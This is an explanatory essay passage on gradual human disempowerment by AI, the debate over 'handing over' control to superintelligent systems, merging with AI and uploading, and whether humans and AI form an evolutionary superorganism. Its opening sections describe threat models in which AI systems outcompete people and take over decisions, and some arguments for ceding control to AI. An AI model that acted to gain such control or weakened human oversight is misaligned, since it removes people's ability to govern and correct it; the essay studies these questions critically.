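Their evidence about oil states is suggestive but not conclusive. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, so strong institutions can survive large revenues that do not come from taxpayers. But Norway still needs people to run its ministries and its army. No state has been able to do without its people, so nobody knows whether goodwill and good laws would be enough to protect people the state did not need.

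Kulveit and colleagues propose remedies including human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue, faster democratic procedures, and AI delegates that represent individual people. They admit that rules limiting AI's influence would sacrifice some of its benefits, which leads back to Bostrom's problem because companies have a reason to evade the rules and countries that adopt them are at a disadvantage.

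### Criticism and later work

The idea of gradual disempowerment spread quickly. Landymore (2026), in *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI*, reported in October that it was the top worry of Jay Chooi, whose company Robocurve evaluates robots in the workplace. Risk researchers have also tried to make the idea more concrete. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents it as a chain that runs from capable AI to widespread use, then to lost jobs, and finally to people who cannot afford basic needs. Governments can watch for these steps, but the chain leaves out the argument's most original point, that people could be well fed and still lose their influence.

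In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the Czech philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that in these scenarios every feedback makes things worse and society slides toward disaster "without meaningful opposition". He thinks this treats technology as a force that moves by itself. People act on what they expect. If customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, people who expect AI to make them powerless may organise against it, and the conflict could change AI's course before machines can replace anyone.

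This is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do consider whether people would notice and resist. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to sway governments and public opinion. But they say little about when resistance would succeed, and Jedlička is right that it often has. Mills (2026) gives him some support, reporting in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some AI leaders privately fear a growing public and political backlash. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about leverage, though, such a backlash is most likely to succeed while employers and governments still need people.

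### Handing over control on purpose

Gradual disempowerment could happen without anyone choosing it, but some people would choose something like it. Teslo (2026) spent three weeks in San Francisco and reports in *Handing over humanity* that an employee of a large AI laboratory told her rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but he saw no other option once superintelligence existed and thought it much better than everyone dying. Parekh (2026), in *AI: ‘Handoverism’*, reports her estimate that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside the laboratories holds some version of this view. The figure is an impression from conversations, not a survey result.

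Alexander defended the idea in October 2026 in *Against Against Handover*. He distinguishes it from successionism, which would let AI rule even at our expense. Under what he calls "handoverism", people still put their own interests first, but conclude that putting AIs that share those interests in charge would serve them best. The most extreme of his five versions, "God", resembles the gardener of his 2014 essay. Once people were satisfied that a godlike AI was fully aligned, meaning that it wanted what is good for them, they would ask it to arrange the world as it saw fit.

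According to Mills, supporters often compare handing control to AI with riding in a self-driving car. Once the machine is clearly safer, they say, insisting on driving yourself makes no sense. The comparison supports letting AI do particular jobs well but not letting it choose humanity's goals, because the passenger in a self-driving car still chooses the destination and a city can withdraw the company's permit.

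Teslo asks how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent, what democracy would mean afterwards, and when most of humanity consented. The first question is the hardest for Alexander, because nearly everything in his proposal depends on the answer. The other two would matter even if the AI were perfect. If people value governing themselves, an AI that shared their values might well refuse to govern them.

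In late November the dispute turned to Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Mills reported that a consensus had formed among some Anthropic employees in favour of safely handing authority to superintelligent systems, and listed remarks by Amodei. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's public statements. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks Amodei's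 writing and plainer statements by other Anthropic leaders suggest otherwise.

"Handing over decisions" can mean giving AI authority that people can take back or giving it away for good. Amodei's remark that society should turn life-critical decisions over to AI fits the first meaning. His 2024 suggestion that AI systems might one day distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people is closer to the second, though he offered it as only one possibility. Kulveit and colleagues would add that reversible handovers can become permanent. Each one may be easy to reverse, but an economy that has made millions of them may not be able to run without the AI.

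Critics of handover disagree about what to do instead. Jack Despain Zhou rejects any single ruler, human or machine. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (2026), he argues that even one person is a coalition of conflicting wills, so there is no unified human will for an AI to serve, and that permanent peace would mean some lose permanently. Parekh expects billions of AIs to work for eight billion people. Mowshowitz thinks every alternative he has seen, except not building superintelligence, is either worse than handover or too unstable to last.

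Bostrom's argument helps explain the difficulty. A single AI in charge can stop the competition that wears away human values, but everyone is at its mercy. No single AI can rule if there are billions of them, but they and their owners compete, and the most ruthless may do best. Zhou's objection is strong against a single ruler but offers no way to stop the competition among many AIs. A stable alliance with a few enforceable rules, which Bostrom also counts as a singleton, might avoid both dangers. Nobody has shown how to build one that would hold against systems much cleverer than its members.

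### The merger side's answer

People who want to merge with AI can accept almost all of this argument and still disagree with its conclusion. Hendrycks and Kulveit describe machines that outcompete people. Advocates of merging reply that if people and machines become one, selection will favor people too. Elon Musk's hopes for Neuralink partly reflect this view, although Mills reports that Musk still expects superintelligence to make humans "like pet Labradors".

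The answer works only if the human part of a merged being contributes at least as much as it uses, or if some authority taxes or bans rival AIs that have no human part. A merged being that devotes a tenth of its resources to its human part and gets nothing useful in return is a hobbyist in the model above, competing with those AIs. It also has to be impossible, or at least disadvantageous, for the rest of the being to shed the human part. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey compares humans in such a union to mitochondria, which have lasted because our cells cannot do without them.

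Bostrom's first scenario directly tests whether being part of what evolution selects protects people. His outsourcers begin as uploads, people who have already merged with machines as completely as anyone could, and selection acts on them. They give up their original minds one module at a time, and each step makes them more competitive. Being part of what is selected does not protect them, because selection keeps the upload going while replacing the parts of its mind.

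So the case for merger also depends on the surviving parts being the ones we care about. A union that kept a person's quick recognition of faces but dropped her friendships and her awareness would not preserve her, even though it had a human component. Defenders could reply that consciousness may be necessary for high intelligence, in which case selection would preserve it. Nobody knows whether it is necessary, and even if it is, the result could still be Bostrom's second scenario, in which everyone is conscious but nobody has any fun.

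## The objection that a merged person may be neither the same person nor a free one

Even if competition spared the human part of a merged being, including its friendships and awareness, the person who enjoyed the future might not be the one who agreed to the operation.

Susan Schneider, an American philosopher of mind, raised this problem in *Should You Merge With A.I.?* (*The New York Times*, 2019). She argues that each of us has essential properties, which we cannot lose without ceasing to exist. A drastic enough enhancement might remove one of them, and the person with superhuman intelligence would then be someone else. So people ought to know what their essential properties are before they redesign their minds.

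Philosophers have never agreed on what those properties are, so in practice Schneider is advising people to be very careful. She doesn't oppose brain chips in general. She calls herself a "techno-progressive" in *The Future of the Mind* (Schneider, 2019), and TNW (2019) quotes her as saying that replacing parts of the brain with a few chips "wouldn't have a dire impact".

In an extract from her book *Artificial You*, Schneider also warns that if microchips cannot support consciousness, a person who replaced the relevant parts of her brain with chips would become a "zombie" that behaves as she did but feels nothing. Schneider has also told Nautilus that uploading would be "suicide". That claim is stronger than her argument supports, since she thinks it is too early to tell whether machines could be conscious.

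### What has to survive

Whether a merger would kill you depends on what you are. On the psychological-continuity view, a later person is you if an unbroken chain of memories, aims and character traits connects the two of you. Schneider writes in Nautilus that Ray Kurzweil and Nick Bostrom hold a version called patternism, in which a person is a pattern of computation that a brain happens to run. On the bodily view, you are a living animal, or its brain, and you last as long as it does. The two views part company over the more extreme grades of merger:

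| | Psychological continuity | Bodily view |
|---|---|---|
| **Daily reliance on AI** | You survive | You survive |
| **Brain-computer interface** | You survive, unless it changes too much too quickly | You survive, because your brain is still alive |
| **Gradual replacement** | You survive, if the new parts support consciousness | You die at some point, though it is hard to say when |
| **Uploading** | You may survive, but a second copy causes trouble | You die |

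A third view, usually traced to the Buddha and David Hume, is that there is no lasting self, only a stream of experiences that we group under one name. If so, merging at any of the four grades cannot end a self, and the only question is what the later experiences would be like. This should comfort anyone who is afraid of uploading, but it also undermines one of the main reasons for wanting it, immortality, because there is no lasting self to preserve.

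Small changes can add up, so brain-computer interfaces may be less safe than the table makes them look. Schneider imagines someone who buys a chip for working memory, years later adds one that connects her to the internet, and then keeps adding more. Supposing that replacing too much of the brain would end the person, Schneider asks whether the limit is 15% or 75%, and finds any choice arbitrary.

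In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished connectedness, which means direct links between a person at two times, such as remembering last summer, from continuity, which means an overlapping chain of such links. Suppose that each year's upgrades remove 5% of the links a woman still has to her original self. After 50 years, about 8% of them remain (0.95⁵⁰). The chain has never broken, so on the continuity view she has survived, although she has little in common with the woman who bought the first chip. Ordinary ageing does something similar between childhood and old age, and we call that survival, but with upgrades a company may decide what the person becomes.

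### Replacing a brain neuron by neuron

The Australian philosopher David Chalmers defends gradual replacement, which he calls gradual uploading. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), he describes a tiny robot that attaches itself to a neuron of a man named Dave, learns how the neuron behaves, and takes its place. The process continues until no neurons are left. Each new part sends the signals that the old one would have sent, so Dave talks and acts as he always did and still says that he is conscious.

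Chalmers asks what happens to Dave's consciousness along the way. If it vanished suddenly, a single neuron would make the difference between a full inner life and none, which is hard to believe. If it faded, Dave would at some stage see in black and white, for example, while sincerely insisting that he saw the usual colours. Chalmers doubts that a mind working normally could be so wrong about itself, and concludes that consciousness would remain throughout.

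The New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks a mind could be that wrong. *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* (Agar, 2011) compares the procedure to Alzheimer's disease in someone whose electronic assistant supplies every name she forgets. She would probably know about the assistant, but Dave might not know what his implants were doing for him. Because he would never fail at a task, nothing would alert him that his mind was shrinking.

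Dave's testimony cannot settle the matter, because in this set-up he would say the same thing either way. Schneider proposes putting chips into the parts of the brain that underlie consciousness and seeing whether patients notice a loss. A reported loss would tell us a great deal, but, as with Dave, a report of no loss would not settle the matter, since the patient might have either a good chip or Agar's problem. So Chalmers has to rely on how implausible the fading is. Some real patients are blind and deny it, but their behavior reveals the blindness, for example when they walk into furniture, while Dave's behavior would not change.

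Consciousness is not enough for survival, since Dave's identical twin would be conscious too. Chalmers supposes that surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month, and calls the result after *n* months Daveₙ. If each Dave is the same person as the one a month earlier, then Dave₁₀₀, who has no neurons, is the original Dave. This resembles the puzzle in which removing one grain of sand never seems to destroy a heap. A critic can answer that survival comes in degrees and that Dave slowly dies. Chalmers replies that our brains also replace their matter over the years, and it would be odd to think this kills us.

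Defenders of the bodily view can reply that ordinary turnover of material keeps an animal alive, while Chalmers's procedure ends its life. Most neurons in the human cortex last a lifetime, rebuilding themselves from food as other living cells do, and this rebuilding stops when a robot replaces the neuron. Defenders can draw this distinction without saying which neuron's replacement is fatal.

Chalmers imagines speeding up the procedure from months to hours and then to seconds, and sees no point at which the person would stop surviving. If there is none, a person might also survive having the whole brain replaced at once. He is less sure of this, because survival may depend on the intermediate stages, as a ship may remain the same ship if its planks are replaced one at a time. He would happily undergo the gradual procedure if staying biological left him too slow, but would hesitate to undergo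 the instant one.

### A scan that leaves the original alive

Suppose that a machine scans Dave's brain without harming him and runs the result on a computer. Chalmers calls the biological person BioDave and the uploaded one DigiDave. BioDave keeps Dave's body and carries on his life, and he will age and die as before. Destructive uploading is much the same procedure, except that it kills BioDave. If DigiDave is not Dave when BioDave survives, it is hard to see how killing BioDave could make DigiDave Dave.

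A believer in uploading could say that a person survives as whichever later being continues him most closely, so DigiDave is Dave only if BioDave is gone. Dave's survival as DigiDave would then depend on what happened to a different body, which seems strange.

Chalmers thinks the better reply comes from Parfit, who discussed a patient whose two brain hemispheres are transplanted into separate bodies and both work well. If only one transplant had succeeded, we would say the patient had survived, and a second success can hardly turn this into a death. But the two survivors are different people, so they cannot both be identical to the patient. Parfit concluded that what matters is continuity of memory and character, which the patient has with both survivors, rather than identity.

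Parfit's conclusion helps people who want to upload, because they no longer have to prove that DigiDave *is* Dave. But it weakens their selfish reason for wanting a more drastic merger. If what matters comes in degrees, the woman with 8% of her links left has little stake in what becomes of her successor, which puts her in much the same position as a successionist leaving the world to an heir.

Goldwater argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that uploading can work only if a mind is abstract in the way a novel is, in which case there could be as many of you as there are copies of a book. Walker accepts something similar in *Personal Identity and Uploading*. He grants that uploading loses the particular individual, but thinks preserving the type of person may be worth that loss.

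Philosophers are divided on this. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey in which 931 philosophers considered a machine that destroys a body and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. Of these, 38% leaned towards calling this survival and 31% towards calling it death. In a 2020 follow-up about uploading itself, about 54% chose death and 27% survival.

### Agar's wager

Agar thinks a sensible person can decide without settling any of this. He models his argument on Blaise Pascal's, that even a small chance of heaven makes belief in God a good bet. Agar's bet concerns the philosopher John Searle's claim that computers only manipulate symbols and never think. Assuming that the procedure destroys the brain, there are four outcomes:

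| | The upload is conscious and is you | The upload is not conscious |
|---|---|---|
| **You refuse** | You live, with modest enhancements | You live, with modest enhancements |
| **You upload** | You live, with enormous enhancements | You are dead |

Agar says that even someone who is 80% sure that computers can think should refuse to upload. Suppose a biological life with modest enhancements is worth 1, death 0 and an uploaded life V. If p is the chance that uploading works, uploading has the higher expected value when pV is greater than 1, which at p = 0.8 means V is above 1.25. So Agar needs to show that an uploaded life would be at most 25% better than a biological life with modest enhancements.

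He gives two reasons to think so. First, huge gains matter less to us than their size suggests. Most people would rather have a one-in-ten chance of $1 million than a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, although the average payout is the same. Second, a radically enhanced mind might stop caring about what it once loved. Parents who fear becoming unable to protect their children should be just as afraid of no longer wanting to protect them.

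These reasons are good for only some people. Someone like Kurzweil might value an uploaded life at 10, and should then accept any chance above 10%. However, Agar's numbers cover only the doubt about whether the upload would be conscious. A person who is 80% sure that it would be, and 60% sure that a conscious upload would be her, has a p of 0.48 and needs a V of about 2.1.

Neil Levy, another philosopher, replied in *Searle's Wager* that a rule against doing anything that might entail death cannot guide action, because it would forbid far too much, including crossing the road. A commentary published by IEET, a think tank, explains that a tiny probability can dominate a choice when the stakes are infinite, as Pascal's were, but not when they are finite. This refutes Agar's looser statement that the wager needs only a probability above zero, but it does not refute the version with numbers.

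Agar concedes that the wager fails for people who are already dying, because they give up very little by uploading. According to Torres, Sam Altman has signed up with the company Nectome to have his brain uploaded when he dies. In the survey *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (2026), 334 American doctors gave a median estimate of 25.5% for the chance that preservation under ideal conditions would keep enough information in the brain for future revival. Most of them don't work on the problem, so the figure is a guess, and preserving the information would not by itself revive anyone.

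### Choosing inside a larger mind

A person might survive a merger and still lose the ability to run her own life. Torres expects uploaded people to share memories and personality traits so easily that they would merge into one "hive mind". J. D. Bernal hoped for a similar outcome, a compound mind.

People can share experiences and remain separate people. Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born joined at the head, have a bridge of tissue between their brains, and their family reports that each can sense some of what the other sees and tastes. Yet when they were small, one liked ketchup and the other hated it.

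Shared aims are more dangerous to freedom than shared memories. If a larger mind could adjust its members' aims until they all agreed, no member would feel coerced or ask to leave. Their agreement would then be no evidence of whether the union was good for them.

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin answered that "union differentiates". He thought that the parts of any true union, whether cells in a body or members of a society, become more distinct by joining. Francis Heylighen expects a global brain to increase individual freedom by giving people more knowledge, resources and options.

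Cells in a body do become more distinct, as Teilhard said. An early embryo's cells can form any tissue, and their descendants include nerve cells a metre long. But as cells specialise, they lose the ability to do other things. A developing red blood cell ejects its nucleus, and most of its genes with it, which leaves more room for the protein that carries oxygen. Teilhard could reply that people who unite through love are nothing like cells. That may be true, but then the body is no evidence for his claim, which rests only on his examples of good teams and lovers, whose members can leave.

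Heylighen's view fares a little better. A body supplies its cells with food, warmth and protection that a solitary amoeba lacks, but it also disposes of them. Every day, tens of billions of cells in an adult destroy themselves in response to chemical signals, and many of them are healthy but no longer needed. The slime mould, Heylighen's preferred comparison for society, is not very reassuring either. When food runs out, the amoebas of one well-studied species crawl together, and about a fifth of them die to form a stalk that lifts the rest to where they can spread.

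Cells have no plans or feelings, so none of this wrongs them. The comparison shows only that parts can be well supplied and still be expendable to the whole. Heylighen is probably right that a global network can multiply people's options. But a person's freedom also depends on who can take those options away, and a cell has no protection against the body.

### Who may join, and who may refuse

To support the prediction that billionaires would keep everyone else out, Torres cites the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff, who argues that billionaires see uploading as an escape from a world they are destroying. But companies usually make more money by selling a technology to billions of people than by hoarding it, and mobile phones spread beyond the rich. If access were wide, the problem would instead be how anyone could refuse.

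In Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022), 60% of Americans said that most people would feel pressure to get a brain chip for faster thinking if the chips became widespread. Some American states have banned employers from requiring implants, but these laws don't protect workers from having to compete with applicants who choose to get them.

Agar doubts that people who refused enhancement would keep their rights for long. The transhumanist James Hughes believes that a democracy could treat enhanced and unenhanced people as equals. Agar thinks this might work while the gap between them was moderate and steady, but not if uploaded minds grew exponentially more powerful. It is uncertain whether they would, but the people relying on Hughes's democracy could not withdraw their consent if Agar was right.

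Schneider wants the future of the mind to be both "a cultural decision and an individual decision", and compares the ethics boards of large AI companies to a fox guarding a henhouse. She is right about the companies, but the two kinds of decision can conflict. If each person may choose freely, those who merge early make it harder for everyone after them to refuse. A society that wanted to keep refusal a realistic option might have to limit what people could gain by merging, and some of those people would call that a loss of freedom too.

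Consent also has to cover what happens later. Rita Leggett, an Australian with severe epilepsy, joined a trial of a brain implant that warned her of approaching seizures, and she came to feel that it was part of her. Its maker, NeuroVista, ran out of money, and she had to have it removed although she badly wanted to keep it. She needed a right to keep the implant, which a right to leave would not have given her.

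Some people would refuse even a safe and reversible merger. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Vallor (2024) objects to calling a machine "superhuman" for solving problems faster when it lacks empathy, moral intelligence and conscious self-reflection. She thinks this language leads people to undervalue their own agency. By her standard, a person who merges to keep up with AI is competing on a measure that leaves out what is best about being human. Her claim that the most ordinary person does vastly more than the most powerful AI has become much less plausible since 2024, but the objection does not depend on it, since a machine could outperform people at every task and still feel nothing. A defender of merging can fairly answer that people may want faster minds for humane purposes, such as curing a disease.

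The Vatican's note *Antiqua et nova*, issued in January 2025, criticises transhumanists for treating the body as an obstacle when it is part of who a person is. A Catholic who accepts this has a reason to refuse uploading even if Chalmers is right about consciousness. The criticism applies much more to people who want to leave their bodies behind than to a paralysed patient who wants to move again.

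### What the public says

In the Pew survey, 81% of highly religious Americans said that brain chips for faster thinking meddle with nature and cross a line, compared with half of the least religious. Overall, 78% would not want such a chip and 20% would. Support depended heavily on the implant's purpose, and 77% favoured implants that help paralysed people move.

In a survey of 10,260 adults reported by Vanian (2022), 59% said widespread use of brain chips would be *more acceptable* if people could turn the effects on and off. The article's headline, *Most people say they're cool with having chips implanted in their brains*, is misleading, because finding chips more acceptable on that condition is very different from wanting one. The result does suggest that people care about being able to change their minds about using one.

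Questions about merging with machines in general meet even more opposition. Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023), in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, asked 1,099 American adults whether they agreed with the sentence "I support a global ban on the development of robot-human hybrids". Among those who had an opinion, 72% agreed, and 71% wanted to ban "AI-enhanced humans". The survey was a supplement to the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey and focused on AI's risks. The main AIMS survey that year focused on the moral treatment of sentient AI, and its figures were slightly lower, at 68% and 66% (*What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*, 2024).

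These majorities are large, but nobody told the respondents what a hybrid was. The Sentience Institute, which runs the survey, says it doesn't know what they had in mind. It presumes they were thinking of science fiction, though an AI-powered hearing aid might count too. Uploading is a more definite idea, and 59% opposed it.

People respond more favorably when the question is worded more gently. EconoTimes' *Survey Finds 39% Would Use Noninvasive Brain Devices* reports that in a 2026 survey of 500 American consumers by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, 39% said they were interested in non-surgical brain sensing for sleep, focus or mood.

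Most Americans have begun the mildest form of merger without a vote on it. Rainie and Anderson (2026) found in *Human Purpose in Peril* that 65% of adults had used a chatbot or similar AI model in the previous week. Among users, 39% said they were growing too dependent on these systems for answers, and 22% had felt manipulated.

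## Does evolutionary biology support the superorganism claim?

A planetary organism could be forming even if people are reluctant to merge with machines, since cells came to form bodies without choosing to. Biologists' research on how separate organisms become parts of a larger one offers a stricter test of the superorganism claim than a list of similarities between railways and arteries.

An evolutionary transition in individuality occurs when units that used to reproduce independently become parts of a larger unit that reproduces as a whole. Natural selection can then act on the larger unit.

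Biologists also use a broader term, "major transition". In *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, Carmel, Shavit and colleagues (2023) explain that it covers the appearance of either a new kind of individual or a new way to pass on information. The two often, but not always, occur together. Language gave our ancestors a new way to pass on information, but it didn't merge them into a new kind of individual, since people who speak a language still have children of their own. So AI could be the ninth major transition, as Kevin Kelly proposed, without creating a superorganism.

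### The cell and the ant colony

Complex cells arose when a bacterium merged with a different kind of microbe, an archaeon, which became its host. At first, each could presumably have survived alone. The bacterium's descendants, the mitochondria, can now multiply only inside our cells, so the partners depend on each other to reproduce. If a cell leaves no descendants, neither do its mitochondria.

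Parts that share a fate can still conflict. A cell contains many mitochondria, and those that copy themselves fastest can spread inside it even if they do less work. In yeast, mitochondria that cannot produce energy normally sometimes take over this way. Most animals limit the competition by inheriting mitochondria only from the mother, so two unrelated sets rarely meet in one embryo. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) argues that inheriting mitochondria from both parents would probably cause conflicts that harm the offspring.

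Ant colonies arose differently, when daughters stayed in the nest and helped their mother to breed. In a typical species today, a young queen flies off, mates, digs a nest and lays eggs that become workers. Once the colony is large enough, it raises males and new queens, and the queens found their own colonies. Workers rarely or never breed, so their genes reach the next generation mainly or only through the relatives they help to raise. In some species, workers attack nestmates that lay eggs, or eat the eggs. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* identifies the main threshold in such a transition as the point when individuals become irreversibly committed to a helper's body.

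Colonies meet the same three conditions for natural selection as wolves do. Rainey notes that honeybee colonies differ from one another, produce offspring colonies, and resemble their parent colonies.

Biologists call a union of relatives, such as an ant colony, "fraternal", and a union of different kinds of partners, such as the complex cell, "egalitarian", though the partners in the second need not end up with equal power. Relatives already share many interests, but their group needs a way to reproduce as a whole. Partners of different kinds can each reproduce from the start, so their reproduction has to be tied together. A planetary organism of humans and machines would have to solve both problems, because it would join people to one another and to AI.

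### Twelve thousand years of growth

Carmel (2023), in *Human societal development*, tried to measure whether human society is going through such a transition. Yohay Carmel and Ayelet Shavit had earlier compared known transitions and found a common pattern. The larger unit grows by many orders of magnitude, its parts specialise, and early in the process the parts lose the ability to live and reproduce apart from it. Carmel calls this inseparability.

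He then looked for the same pattern in human history. For each period he took the largest polity, meaning a single political unit such as a tribe, city-state or empire, and estimated its population. He also estimated how many occupations people had in leading societies of the time:

| Society | When | People | Occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging tribes | Before 15,000 years ago | Hundreds | 2–4 |
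| Uruk, in Mesopotamia | From 5,800 years ago | About 40,000 at its peak | More than 10 |
| Egypt | 5,100–3,900 years ago | 0.9 million, then more | More than 60 |
| Persian Empire | 2,500 years ago | 17–35 million | No estimate |
| Roman Empire | 2,000 years ago | Tens of millions | Several hundred |
| Modern states | Today | More than a billion in the largest | Thousands |

The largest polity grew roughly ten-million-fold in 12,000 years, while world population grew only about two-thousandfold. People therefore gathered into much larger units as they became more numerous.

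The evidence for inseparability is weaker. A few foragers could leave their band and start again because each had most of the skills the band needed, but a weaver and a clerk who left Uruk could not have rebuilt the city. Carmel therefore treats separation as nearly impossible in every city-state, kingdom and nation since the first cities. But he has no data on how often groups broke away in the distant past. He infers inseparability from specialisation, so it is not really a third independent piece of evidence.

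Carmel recorded only new highs, which suited his aim of finding out when societies first reached each scale. But the resulting line cannot fall, so it does not show the collapse of Rome. He regards such collapses as a sign that the transition is at an early stage, because the first primitive organisms probably did not last long either. We would also expect frequent collapse if societies were not organisms at all.

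His most telling result is that no breeding caste has appeared in human societies, even in a society of billions. In the biological transitions he studied, the first specialists are breeders. Some cells or insects reproduce and the rest do not, and this division appears in groups of only hundreds. Other specialists appear much later, in groups of more than a million. Human societies, by contrast, have had specialists such as potters and soldiers since they reached a few thousand people.

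Carmel's answer draws on the biologist Eva Jablonka, who argued that a society can become more complex because its members change their behaviour. This can happen without anyone dying out or leaving more offspring, so a cultural transition may not need a breeding caste. The hypothesis could therefore still hold, but the further human history departs from the biological pattern, the less we can infer from biological cases about where it is going. Carmel acknowledges that the differences cast doubt on using the same name for both.

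He offers four predictions for testing the idea. As a society becomes more complex:

1. its control over its members should rise gradually, and fall only suddenly, after a collapse;
2. it should meet more of their basic needs, or meet them more fully;
3. a growing share of conflicts between a person and society should end in society's favour;
4. the size of its population should depend less on climate.

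The second and fourth would probably come true if societies simply became richer. The third is more useful, because wealth alone is no reason for courts to rule against individuals more often. Carmel suggests testing it by surveying the outcomes of trials between states and individuals.

Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, warns against accepting the first prediction too easily. People who believe that losing their autonomy is a natural result of complexity may stop resisting it, and rulers may use the belief to justify control. He cites David Graeber and David Wengrow's evidence that some of the earliest cities, in Mesopotamia, the Indus Valley and Ukraine, had less top-down rule. This danger does not make the prediction false, but the early cities suggest that complexity can increase without much central control.

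### Interdependence is not reproduction

Nejad Kourki mainly objects that people can become completely dependent on one another without their society gaining the ability to reproduce. A baker relies on farmers, miners and electricians, but when she has a child, her country does not reproduce. Natural selection produces new kinds of individual by acting on a population of reproducers, and he finds no such population among human societies.

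Societies do compete, and some replace others, but this may not be enough to support the superorganism claim. Daniel McShea, a biologist at Duke University, explains why in *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality* (2023). He distinguishes three ways selection can work. A living thing can leave more offspring than its rivals. It can outgrow them, as one clone of aspen trees spreads over a hillside faster than another. Or it can outlast them, as a microbe does by sealing itself in a tough cyst.

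Only reproduction is good at producing complex adaptations, because it tests many variants at once. An oak can drop thousands of slightly different acorns in a year. Most states never establish another state, and although societies occasionally split or send out colonies, McShea thinks they mostly grow or persist. The philosopher Kim Sterelny, whom Nejad Kourki quotes, similarly argues that a community is not fitter just because it gains people, any more than a large tree is fitter just because it has more cells.

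This is the strongest of McShea's four reasons. He also argues that human groups have poor boundaries. A cell has a membrane, but a person may belong to an international company, a church, a tennis club and a family that spans two countries. McShea compares these overlapping groups to a box of chocolates that have begun to melt together. Selection cannot act on one group rather than another if there is no clear boundary between them.

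Stephen Stearns, an American evolutionary biologist, asked in 2007 whether humans are stalled part way through a transition from individual to group. By Carmel's account, Stearns thought that cultural evolution had favoured cooperation, but that this effect weakens as groups grow and people become loyal to many of them. McShea quotes Stearns's suggestion that the transition may have stalled when "group boundaries became fuzzy". Believers in the planetary organism take trade, travel and communication across borders as their best evidence that it is forming. If Stearns is right, these same links stopped nations or tribes from becoming organisms.

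McShea also finds that human specialisation is too easy to reverse. A liver cell never turns into a nerve cell, but a firefighter can become a pianist, and women can do almost any other work while bearing and raising children. Almost any small group of men and women could therefore start a new society.

Finally, the parts of a true organism tend to lose parts of their own. The cells of animals and plants have fewer internal structures than free-living single cells, and some worker ants have no ovaries. Humans have lost nothing comparable apart from some brain size. Unlike our cells, a person can still survive alone in the wild, at least physically.

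McShea admits that these judgements are mostly impressions, because nobody has counted cross-border ties or offspring societies in the way his argument requires. He also leaves aside the possibility that a transition has begun but is incomplete, which is what Carmel proposes. So McShea and Carmel disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, though McShea doubts that humans are "even on the same road" as ants.

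Other researchers think our ancestors completed the transition long ago. ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection 17* argues that they suppressed competition within their groups so well that each group became the primate equivalent of a single organism. In a talk at the KLI, a research institute in Austria, Tim Waring blamed vague definitions for the conflicting conclusions, with some researchers holding that genetic mixing stalled a human transition and others that institutions or large societies completed it. The argument for a completed transition is serious, but it concerns many small groups that competed with one another, so even if it is right, it does not support the claim of a single organism that covers the Earth.

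### Three routes to a human-AI individual

Rainey agrees with the sceptics about societies. His 2023 paper accepts that one society can replace another, but likens this to grey squirrels replacing red ones in Britain. Human groups would become units of selection only if some outside power assigned people to groups, stopped them from moving or having children outside the group, and let successful groups split and replace the others. He thinks there is a negligible chance that groups would ever do this without compulsion.

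He thinks a union between people and AI is much more likely, because an outside arrangement can make two unrelated things reproduce together. He demonstrates this with an experiment on 60 small communities of bacteria. Each began with equal amounts of two strains, identical except that one glowed red and the other green, so they looked yellow together. Every 48 hours, the experimenters discarded half the communities and used two samples from each of the others to start replacements.

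When the experimenters chose the survivors at random, the green strain took over because it grew slightly faster, but when they kept the yellowest communities, the mixture was still there after 35 rounds. The experimenters had supplied a way of reproducing as a community, which the bacteria had not evolved, and selection between communities then overcame selection between cells. Rainey calls such an arrangement a scaffold, and he expects that if it lasts long enough, the partners will evolve ways to stay together without it.

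A law could provide a scaffold for people and AI by requiring everyone to carry an AI assistant and parents to copy their assistant's contents to a new one for each child. The pairs of person and assistant would differ, some pairs would have more children than others, and the children would inherit something from both the parent and the assistant, so the pairs would meet all three conditions for natural selection. Rainey notes that families already hand down phones with their apps and data. He worries that governments or religious groups would tamper with what children inherit.

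The arrangement would satisfy the definition, but selection probably wouldn't have time to do much. Suppose each year's software update replaces a fifth of what is distinctive about a family's assistant. After 25 years, roughly a human generation, about 0.4% would be left to pass on (0.8²⁵ ≈ 0.004). Stored memories might last longer than the software, but most of the assistant's abilities would still come from a company that supplies the same model to millions of families. Pairs would then differ little in their AI, which would give selection little to act on.

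In 2025 Rainey and the ecologist Michael Hochberg asked more broadly whether humans and AI could become one evolutionary individual. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists the early signs they saw. AI already influences whom people meet and which jobs they get, people and AI systems shape each other through feedback, and people increasingly rely on AI to remember and decide. They suggest that AI could become "a core architectural element of an emerging collective individual", as quoted in the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025). Nejad Kourki's objection applies to these signs, because they show growing dependence but not that anything is reproducing as a unit.

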